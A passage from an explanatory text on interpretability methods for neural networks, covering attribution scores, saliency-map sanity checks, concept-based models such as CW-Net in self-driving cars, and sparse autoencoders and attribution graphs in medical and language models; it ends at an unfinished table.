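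This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores for a particular hospital's network are useless. The team therefore trained networks on five tables and three image collections, and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of raising or lowering an input, or the output's sensitivity to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests scored individual pixels, though, and a doctor is more likely to ask about a region.

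As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and that the output never changes faster than the input. If it can, their formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.6^*n* that *n* random trials will reveal it, or 92% for five trials. For ten inputs at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 trials. That many trials is practical for a small model. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 altered copies in under three seconds on a laptop.

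### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

People often use scores to rank variables, for example to name the main reason for refusing a loan. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows why such rankings are unreliable when variables are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio often are. A model can rely mainly on either one and predict about equally well, which is a case of the Rashomon effect. Retraining with a different random seed may therefore reverse their ranking.

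They prove that a ranking can't have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it matches the order of importance in each model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, so it puts every pair of variables in order.

If two equally good models rely on the variables in opposite orders, a ranking must either change with the model, be wrong about one of the models, or call the variables tied. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend reporting ties and averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% in their tests.

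The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. A computer checked the proofs, which confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The result also concerns a variable's importance across a whole dataset, while a patient usually wants to know about one decision. An average over 25 models describes what such models tend to use, which may differ from what the hospital's model used.

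### Heat maps from scrambled networks

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even after every layer had been randomized.

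In the integrated gradients map of one photograph, the bird was still visible after the team had scrambled many layers, but the positive and negative scores were no longer in the right places. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Someone looking only at the map's brightness could have missed this. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, which preserves the image's shapes.

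In a second test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the shuffled-label network had learned nothing general about digits. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures very similar to some of the heat maps.

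The results of these tests depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed, because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. So an engineer should run the test on images from the intended task. Even then, passing shows only that the map depends on the network, because nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

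### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers can also test a heat map by comparing it with an expert's drawing. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with outlines that radiologists drew around abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally performed best, but all seven methods located the abnormalities less accurately than a human expert did. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small or complicated in shape, as one would expect from such coarse maps.

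*MedicalPatchNet* uses the same collection of outlines to measure the hit rate, a common measure of how often the map's highest point falls inside the outline. This test is lenient, because a map can score a hit and still cover half the chest. A stricter measure divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM averaged 0.72 on this measure across 912 CT images. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 84% of their area. The 0.72 average comes from the model's own developers, and heat maps for another network or disease may do worse.

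In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps on chest X-rays and found that 95 at least partly matched the expected area, but nine visibly highlighted irrelevant marks. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review can't show what the maps look like when the network is wrong. The paper advises treating a Grad-CAM heat map as a rough guide to where the disease is, not as an outline of it.

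Agreement with radiologists shows that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful to the network. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores badly against the radiologist's outline. A bad score may therefore mean that the map misrepresents what the network used, or that the network used the wrong evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experimental test that could separate these two kinds of error, so they chose their method for its mathematical properties.

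### When attributions are useful

Defenders of attributions can reply that the scores have a narrower use than people usually assume. A Shapley score divides the difference between two outputs among the inputs, which is useful if the user cares about that particular difference. It doesn't predict what will happen if an input changes.

In the earlier additive model for intensive care, the 80-year-old patient had a total of −1.1, which meant a risk of 25%. The doctor wants to know why the risk is higher than yesterday, when the total was −2.9 and the risk 5%. Yesterday the patient's heart rate was 75 instead of 120, and blood oxygen was 98% instead of 93%. With yesterday's values as the baseline, the rise of 1.8 in the total divides into 1.1 for heart rate, 0.7 for oxygen and 0 for age. With an average patient as the baseline, age would probably have received a large score, which would be correct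 but wouldn't explain the change since yesterday.

This model has no interactions, so each score also equals the amount the total would fall if that variable returned to yesterday's value. In a network, heart rate and oxygen might interact, and the scores would not show how. But if only one variable has changed, a complete method assigns it the whole difference in output, in any network. Bilodeau and colleagues also accept that gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and that most methods work on linear models.

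Scores can also be useful as clues. Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME's score for "Posting" by counting how often the word occurred in the training data. An engineer who does the same loses only some time when a score is misleading, but a doctor with one patient may have no way to check.

### Checks before showing a heat map

An engineer can carry out most of these checks in an afternoon for a network that runs quickly:

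1. Write down the question that the map should answer, and choose a baseline that fits it. Repeat the calculation with a second reasonable baseline. If the map changes a lot, show both or neither.
2. Check the arithmetic. Scores from integrated gradients should add up to the difference in output, and LIME's surrogate should come with its R².
3. Scramble the network's parameters and make the map again, keeping positive and negative scores in different colours. If it looks the same, reject the method for this task.
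4. Make a map for a different answer. If the maps for "pneumonia" and "collapsed lung" are nearly identical, neither explains why the network chose one over the other.
5. Replace the highlighted region with realistic healthy tissue and run the network again, then do the same for a region of equal size that the map ignores. The first change should affect the output more. A plain grey patch is a poor replacement, because the output may change just because the network has never seen one.
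6. Look at maps for wrong answers as well as right ones, since users most need help with the wrong ones. Networks with deliberately planted shortcuts provide a harder test (see "Testing whether explanations help people catch errors").

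## Expressing decisions in human concepts

A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a network, but not what the network detected there. If the map for "collapsed lung" highlights one side of the chest, the network may have responded to the edge of the lung or to a chest tube. The radiologist wants to know whether the tube affected the result. "Chest tube" is a *concept*, a property that people have a name for.

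Researchers can test a finished network for a concept without changing the network, or they can rebuild it to score a list of named concepts and base its decision only on those scores.

### Testing a trained network for a concept

The best-known test is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. An engineer who suspects that a network recognises collapsed lungs by their chest tubes would use it as follows:

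1. She collects X-rays that show a chest tube and a random set of other X-rays.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer.
3. She fits a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the chest tubes, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each X-ray of a collapsed lung, she calculates whether the score for "collapsed lung" would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
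5. She works out the share of these X-rays for which it would rise. This is the TCAV score.
6. She repeats the procedure with vectors made from random sets of images. If they give similar scores, the result for chest tubes is probably an accident.

Suppose the layer has only two units and the vector for chest tubes is (0.8, 0.6). For one X-ray, the gradient of the "collapsed lung" score is 0.5 for the first activation and −0.2 for the second. A small step along the vector raises the score at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28. If the "collapsed lung" score rises for 90 of 100 X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.9. TCAV counts only the direction of each effect, so a concept with a tiny effect on those 90 X-rays gets the same TCAV score as one with a decisive effect.

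The network does not have to be trained on the concept. For example, an engineer can test whether the concept "woman" affects how strongly a network recognises someone as a doctor (the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). But she has to think of the concept first. She also has to collect the images by hand, which De Santis, Tong and colleagues consider a practical limitation (*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, 2026).

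Her choice of images can also mislead her. If most of her chest-tube X-rays come from Mount Sinai and most of those without tubes come from NIH, the boundary may separate X-rays by hospital instead of by whether they show a tube. A high score would then show that the network relies on differences between the hospitals' images. To avoid this, she needs X-rays with and without tubes from the same wards and scanners.

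### Forcing the decision through named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that base their decisions only on scores for human concepts. One of them grades arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale. It first scores medical concepts, such as bone spurs, and its final part computes the grade from those scores alone. The layer of concept scores is called the bottleneck.

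In one version, training minimises (error in the grade) + λ × (error in the concepts). A larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right, even if the grades become less accurate. The paper used a λ of 1 for knees and 0.01 for identifying birds, and reports accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on both tasks. The training images need labels for every concept as well as for the final answer, and labelling them can take experts a long time.

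A doctor can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. Suppose the severity is 0.5 + 2 × (bone spur) + 1 × (narrow joint), and the network scores these concepts at 0.9 and 0.2, which gives a severity of 2.5. If a radiologist sees no bone spur, she can set that score to 0 and leave the other unchanged, and the severity falls to 0.7.

*A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) describes a system for diagnosing skin lesions. A pretrained model identifies clinical concepts in the image, and a large language model makes a diagnosis from them. Doctors can read and correct the concepts, and the paper reports that these corrections improved diagnoses. However, the step from the concepts to the diagnosis is opaque.

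### How CW-Net changes a driving network

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional put a concept layer into a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). They called their method CW-Net, for "concept-wrapper network". Nature published the work on 2 September 2026, but the figures below are from the 2024 preprint and may differ from the published ones. For example, MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes larger online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas.

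CW-Net works on the planning stage, which receives a list of objects instead of raw images. The original planner was a neural network that chose a trajectory, the path the car should follow, in four steps:

1. It condensed the scene into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. It proposed several trajectories.
3. It combined *h* with each trajectory τ to produce a new list of numbers, *E*(*h*, τ).
4. Its last layer, *R*, turned each of these lists into a reward, which was higher the more the trajectory resembled human driving. The car followed the trajectory with the highest reward.

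The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. To build CW-Net, they froze everything except the last layer and replaced that layer with two new ones. A concept classifier, *C*, scores concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, *R*′, then computes the reward from those scores alone:

reward = *R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, τ)))

The classifier learned to predict the type of situation from labeled training examples. The new reward layer learned to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. A screen in the car shows the concept scores for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

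In simulations on nuPlan, a large public benchmark, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a standstill.

The concept classifier did much worse. Its average accuracy was 54%, its precision 23% and its recall 77%. Precision is the share of flagged situations in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of situations with the concept that the classifier flags. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31 out of 1.

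A hypothetical concept that matched all three averages would be present in about 164 of 1,000 situations. The classifier would flag it in 549 situations, correctly in 126 and wrongly in 423, and would miss it in the remaining 38 where it was present. A classifier that never flagged the concept would be 84% accurate.

MIT News reports that the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes, which lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings. But the newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (The Rundown AI) notes that the supplementary results still show classification errors.

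### Three episodes with a safety driver

Kenny and colleagues tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They describe three situations in which the driver had misunderstood the car.

A self-driving car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen indicated that the car was close to another vehicle. When the driver manually moved the car further from the parked vehicles, the score for that concept fell and the car set off. The car used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the planner, so the decision to stop didn't pass through them. The driver's experiment, rather than the network's design, is therefore the evidence for the explanation.

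The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But CW-Net's score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The curves for the concept score and the speed barely changed, with differences of 1.12 and 1.6, compared with more than 200 for random events. This rules out the cone as the cause but doesn't show what made the planner act as if a vehicle had stopped ahead. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it detects a concept.

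The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception stage had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. The low score gave the driver good reason to be careful, which the safe stops alone would not have done.

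The team then recreated these situations online for 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and a control group saw generic ones. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

The study shows that people will give up a wrong belief when they see a good explanation. But the driver's first guess was wrong in all three situations, so participants never had to reject a misleading concept score in favour of a correct guess. With a precision of 23%, that situation could be common. Agreeing with a belief also doesn't mean that a driver would take the wheel in time. According to The Rundown AI, the project's website says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that screens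 in production cars must avoid distracting them.

### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the new reward layer receives only the concept scores. If the planner ranks one trajectory above another, the difference must come from those scores. When a network instead outputs a list of concepts alongside its driving commands, the concepts don't necessarily affect the commands.

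The guarantee covers the scores but not the accuracy of their names. A unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" might respond to something else that often occurs in the same situations. The reward equation gives a reason to suspect this. The planner compares trajectories within one scene, so if the concept scores described only the scene, every trajectory would get the same reward. At least some scores must therefore also depend on the trajectory. Drivers usually brake when they approach a stopped vehicle, so that unit may partly represent "this trajectory brakes". If it does, a high score just before the car stops is to be expected and is weak evidence of why it stopped.

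An engineer could check this by keeping the trajectory fixed and adding a stopped vehicle to the scene. If the unit's label is accurate, the unit should respond strongly to the vehicle. She should also change the trajectory in the same scene to see how much of the score depends on braking.

The guarantee also covers only one part of the car. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes for Motional that "if the car brakes, it’s because a given concept triggered it", but he later explains that the backup system did the braking in the cyclist test. Kenny and colleagues left a fourth episode out of the online study because the part of the planner that proposes trajectories had caused the braking. If every proposed trajectory involves braking, the car will brake regardless of the concept scores.

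The concepts explain CW-Net, not the planner it imitates. This is no problem when the car runs CW-Net. But if a company kept the original planner in its cars and used CW-Net only to explain it, CW-Net would be a surrogate, and the company would have to measure its fidelity to the planner.

### Extra information in the concept scores

Concept scores can carry information beyond what their labels describe, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose the knee network gives "bone spur" a score of 0.80 in mild cases and 0.95 in severe ones. A doctor reads both as "yes", but the final layer can use the difference to determine the grade. That difference may come from anything in the image, including the hospital's marker.

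An engineer can test for this by taking X-rays for which experts have labelled every concept and replacing the network's scores with the experts' answers. If the network uses the concepts as labelled, the grades should stay as accurate or improve. If they become less accurate, the original scores probably contained extra information. Scores typical of "no" and "yes", such as 0.1 and 0.9, give a fairer test than exactly 0 and 1, because the final layer may never have received such extreme values in training.

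She can also change one score at a time. In the traffic cone recording, for example, she could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value for every trajectory and rerun the reward layer. If the planner still stopped the car, other scores were enough to cause the stop, and the explanation on the screen would be incomplete at best.

De Santis and colleagues demonstrated leakage by replacing concept names with random words, such as "bird pizza". They tested an earlier method, VLG-CBM, on photographs of 200 bird species. The model used only one or two concepts per prediction, yet it was nearly as accurate as the original black box, which was right 77% of the time. This was possible because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular species and looks for it only in their photographs. If "bird pizza" is marked as present only in photographs of one species, a network that learns to detect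 it has learned to detect the species. When the team labelled each concept across all the photographs, accuracy fell substantially.

Leakage can also occur because there are too many concepts. Suppose a black box's last layer has two activations, *a* and *b*, and two meaningless concepts have scores of *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the scores is *a*, and half their difference is *b*, so the final layer can recover all the information in the activations from the scores. The same can happen with hundreds of activations if there are about as many concepts.

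One remedy is to limit how many concepts contribute to each decision, which also keeps the explanation short enough to read. De Santis and colleagues define a concept's contribution as the absolute value of its score times its weight, and count the fewest concepts that make up at least 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 2, 1, 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 10. The largest three add up to 9 and the largest four to 9.7, so the count is four.

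The limit reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. In the bird test, the team's own method was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when it used three to five per decision. With ten or more, the random words did about as well. Even under a strict limit, random words gave much higher accuracy than chance.

### Concepts taken from the trained network

People usually choose the concepts in advance or ask a language model for a list, and the list may not suit the images. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. Their method, M-CBM, instead begins with what a trained network has already learned:

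1. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating mixed activations (covered in "Finding features and circuits inside the network"), finds recurring patterns in the network's activations.
2. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a pattern and ten that don't, and proposes a name for it.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a final layer learns to choose the answer from a weighted sum of the concept scores.

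A pattern's name is only a guess about what the pattern represents. The third step trains the new layer to detect what GPT-4.1 labelled, so the layer doesn't rely on that guess being right.

The team tested M-CBM on images of skin lesions from seven diagnostic categories, with about 10,000 images for training and 1,500 for testing. M-CBM produced 73 concepts, which cost about $12 to name and label. The table gives the results when an average of five concepts account for 95% of the total contribution. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the seven categories, with each category weighted equally so that common lesions don't dominate.

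| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| M-CBM | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| VLG-CBM, each concept labelled across all images | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| LF-CBM (concepts from a language model) | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| DN-CBM (concepts from a general image model), better version | 43.9% | 42.5% |

M-CBM was clearly the best of the concept models, but it made about 100 more mistakes than the black box on the 1,500 test images, a gap of about seven percentage points. De Santis says in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that black-box models still outperform the method. The gap shrinks to about four points when results are averaged over limits of five to 30 concepts. But the bird test suggests that part of this improvement could be leakage, so the larger gap, measured under a stricter limit, is a safer guide to what the named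 concepts can do.

In one case, M-CBM misdiagnosed a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, mainly because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. When the team set that concept's value to zero, the model produced the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist using the model could check the image for such nests, a much more specific task than judging whether a highlighted region looks suspicious.

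It is hard to estimate how often she would need to correct a concept, because no expert labels were available for the lesions. The concept scores had an average AUC of 0.81 when measured against GPT-4.1's labels, and 0.67 for the worst tenth of concepts. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes. It agreed with people's labels for bird photographs 69% of the time when given 25 photographs at once and 74% when given one at a time, although the people's labels were also unreliable.

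De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that although the final layer is readable, the detection of each concept remains a black box. For example, ink that a doctor drew on the skin might cause the model to detect "blue-gray nests". The dermatologist would see that the concept was wrong, but someone would have to alter the image or examine the activations that produced the score to learn that the ink was the cause.

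## Finding features and circuits inside the network

The activations behind a concept score, such as the one for "blue-gray nests", are hard to read because of superposition, in which the same units represent several properties. Researchers try to separate these properties into *internal features*, patterns of activations that each represent one property. They then trace *circuits*, connected sets of features that combine to produce an answer.

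### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on another network's activations. It has a *dictionary* of directions, usually many more than there are activations, and it describes each list of activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations for a list of activations *x*:

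*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The encoder (*W*_enc and *b*_enc) computes *z*, which has one number for each dictionary entry, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder (*W*_dec and *b*_dec) multiplies each entry's direction by its number in *z* and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in *z*)

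The left term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right term is a penalty that keeps most entries at 0. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse.

The driving network with two units stored a cyclist as the arrow (1, 0), a puddle as (−0.5, 0.87) and a road sign as (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned these three arrows and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, with biases of 0 and λ of 0.1. For a lone cyclist, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so *z* is (1, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.1. An engineer can read a value of 1 for "cyclist" instead of two activations that mean little on their own.

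The penalty is needed because the three arrows add up to zero, so the same activations also equal two cyclists plus a puddle plus a sign. That description is just as exact, but the penalty gives it a loss of 0.4.

However, the penalty favours short descriptions, and these can be false. When a cyclist and a puddle appear together, *z* is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is only half as strong as it should be, which gives a loss of 0.35. Training could reduce this to 0.1 by adding a fourth entry for "cyclist and puddle", doubling the encoder's weights and setting its biases to −1. But the cyclist entry would then stay at 0 whenever there was also a puddle, so an engineer who searched the logs for it would miss those cyclists. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this fault, called feature absorption, in real dictionaries and gives the example of an entry for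 American cities that leaves out New York and Los Angeles.

### Labelling the entries of a radiology model

Training produces entries without names, and a large dictionary has too many for people to label. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, therefore used a language model to label the entries for MAIRA-2, which drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They took activations from the middle of its 32 layers, where each token (a word, part of a word or part of an image) has a list of 4,096 numbers. Their dictionary had 16,384 entries, about 256 of them active at a time. They labelled each entry as follows:

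1. They collected examples that strongly activated the entry and an equal number that didn't activate it.
2. GPT-4o read 50 of these examples and wrote a short label.
3. A language model read the label and up to 200 new examples, and guessed which ones activated the entry.
4. The team scored the guesses with F1, the combination of precision and recall.

One of the best labels, with an F1 of 0.96, was for descriptions of chest tubes being placed or removed. An engineer who suspected that the model recognised a collapsed lung by its chest tube could start with that entry. But only 288 entries (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from tossing a coin. Even 0.75 is not a very high threshold, because always guessing "active" scores 0.67 when half the examples are active. The labels also tended to be too general.

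The team gave GPT-4o only the text because it doubted the model could read X-rays reliably. MAIRA-2 can also receive the patient's previous report, so the chest tube entry might respond to words in that report rather than to a tube in the image.

A good label describes when an entry is active, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test this by switching the entry off or turning it up and seeing what changes. Bouzid and colleagues multiplied an entry's direction by 10, added it to or subtracted it from the activations at every token, and compared the new reports with the originals. Ideally, only the finding named in the label would change. They report "mixed success". Some interventions changed only the intended finding, but others also changed unrelated parts of the report, changed only unrelated parts, or had no visible effect.

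Researchers have also applied the method to other medical models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few dictionary entries could replace the long list of numbers that a medical image model computes for each image. In the best case, ten entries preserved 87.8% of the performance on later tasks, and the full dictionary reconstructed the original numbers with an R² of 0.941. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that dictionary entries for a chest X-ray model were easier to interpret than the model's own units. In pathology, Bouzid and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found several recognisable tissue properties in an image model but checked them only by eye.

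An engineer could use the same procedure on a driving network. In the traffic cone episode, CW-Net's score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose when no vehicle was ahead, and its output didn't show why. The engineer could train a sparse autoencoder on the numbers that feed into that score, look for entries that became active before each stop, and switch them off to see whether the score still rose.

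### Tracing one answer through a language model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how they produce the next ones. A *transcoder* imitates a step of that calculation. In each layer of a transformer, it takes the same input as the small network that follows attention and learns to reproduce that network's output using only a few active entries.

Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which an entry in one layer can also contribute to the output of every later layer. The transcoder's estimate of the small network's output in layer ℓ is

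*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *W*(ℓ′→ℓ) *a*(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

where *a*(ℓ′) lists the activations of the entries in layer ℓ′ and *W* holds their directions. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimates and the real outputs, plus a penalty for active entries. To explain one answer, the team builds an *attribution graph*:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record its attention patterns and the active entries.
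2. Replace the small networks with the transcoder, keep attention fixed, and add an error term for everything the transcoder fails to reproduce. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model for this prompt.
3. For each pair of connected entries, multiply the earlier entry's activation by the weight of the connection. The result is its contribution to the later entry.
4. Work backwards from the answer and delete the entries and connections that have little influence on it.
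5. Label the remaining entries and group similar ones by hand.
6. Suppress a group in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose an entry for "pregnant" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to "pre-eclampsia", a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. "High blood pressure" has an activation of 1.5 and a connection of 0.4, and "headache" has an activation of 1 and a connection of 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its connection gives contributions of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.9. "Pre-eclampsia" becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold.

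*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a medical case. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances.

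In the graph, entries for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms activated entries for pre-eclampsia, although that word was not in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Other entries represented an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The pre-eclampsia entries then activated entries for two more signs of the condition, visual problems and protein in the urine, which matched the model's two most likely answers.

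The team suppressed the pre-eclampsia entries in the original model. The entries for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on pre-eclampsia, and that the graph was more than a plausible explanation.

But this was a textbook case, and the results were less clear for another prompt, which described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model chose to ask about chest pain, which was a sensible question. Entries for a blocked heart artery contributed to that choice, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another, so a doctor would not get a clear reason for the question.

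### From 30 million entries to one diagram

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the published examples, which come from these successes, show only a small part of what the model computed.

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million entries, about 235 of them active for each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller language model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million entries had an error of 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues ran this smaller model with the transcoder in place of its small networks and without error terms. It predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time, excluding easy cases where the original gave one token a probability of at least 80%. Adding the error terms brings the match to 100% for any single prompt, but nobody can interpret them.

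The dictionary is itself hard to read, because going through 30 million labels at one per second would take almost a year. A graph for a single prompt contains far fewer entries, but it can have millions of connections before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues show how much completeness a graph loses when pruned, using one prompt in which the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important inputs that come from entries still in the graph, rather than from error terms or deleted entries.

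| Items left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 items are too many for a simple diagram, so a person has to label and group them. Both steps introduce errors that the completeness figure doesn't include. In a study of addition, the team could check each entry against every sum of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled several. They thought one entry meant "the sum ends in 5", but it meant that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. A wrong label is much harder to notice in medicine, where nobody can list every possible case.

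Groups can hide differences between their members. One group for Michael Jordan included an entry that responded more strongly to the word "synergy". But grouping is often unavoidable because entries can be too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no entry active for all twelve. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but tend to split properties even further.

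The final diagram is therefore a summary of a summary. If a box labelled "pre-eclampsia" includes an entry for high blood pressure in general, the diagram may look right to a doctor and still misdescribe the model. Suppressing the whole box wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would switch off the general entry along with the ones specific to pre-eclampsia.

The graphs also treat the model's attention as given, which can leave out the most important step. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option marked B, but did not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper,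 also explains attention, but without a substitute model, which avoids the transcoder's reconstruction errors.

### Simple probes and random dictionaries

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The detectors had to work on kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, much like the flat boundary in TCAV. Probes also needed little computation, and the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for now.

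One reply is that this was the wrong test. An engineer can train a probe only for a property she has already thought of, but a dictionary might reveal one that nobody suspected, such as the protective effect of asthma in the pneumonia data. A detector limited to a few dictionary entries might also work badly even if every entry stood for a real property.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also examined whether sparse autoencoders help find misleading correlations and faulty data. The autoencoders seemed promising, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that apparent gains repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. They don't rule out other uses, and they cite earlier successes, such as removing bias from classifiers, though each of these studies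 examined only one example.

The sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the entries correspond to anything in the network. The team created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, to compare each dictionary with the right answer. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. A dictionary for a hospital's X-ray model could therefore have entries for ordinary chest X-rays but none for a rare disease.

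The team then trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping part of each dictionary random or nearly random. These scored almost as well as normal dictionaries:

| Test | Partly random | Normal |
|---|---|---|
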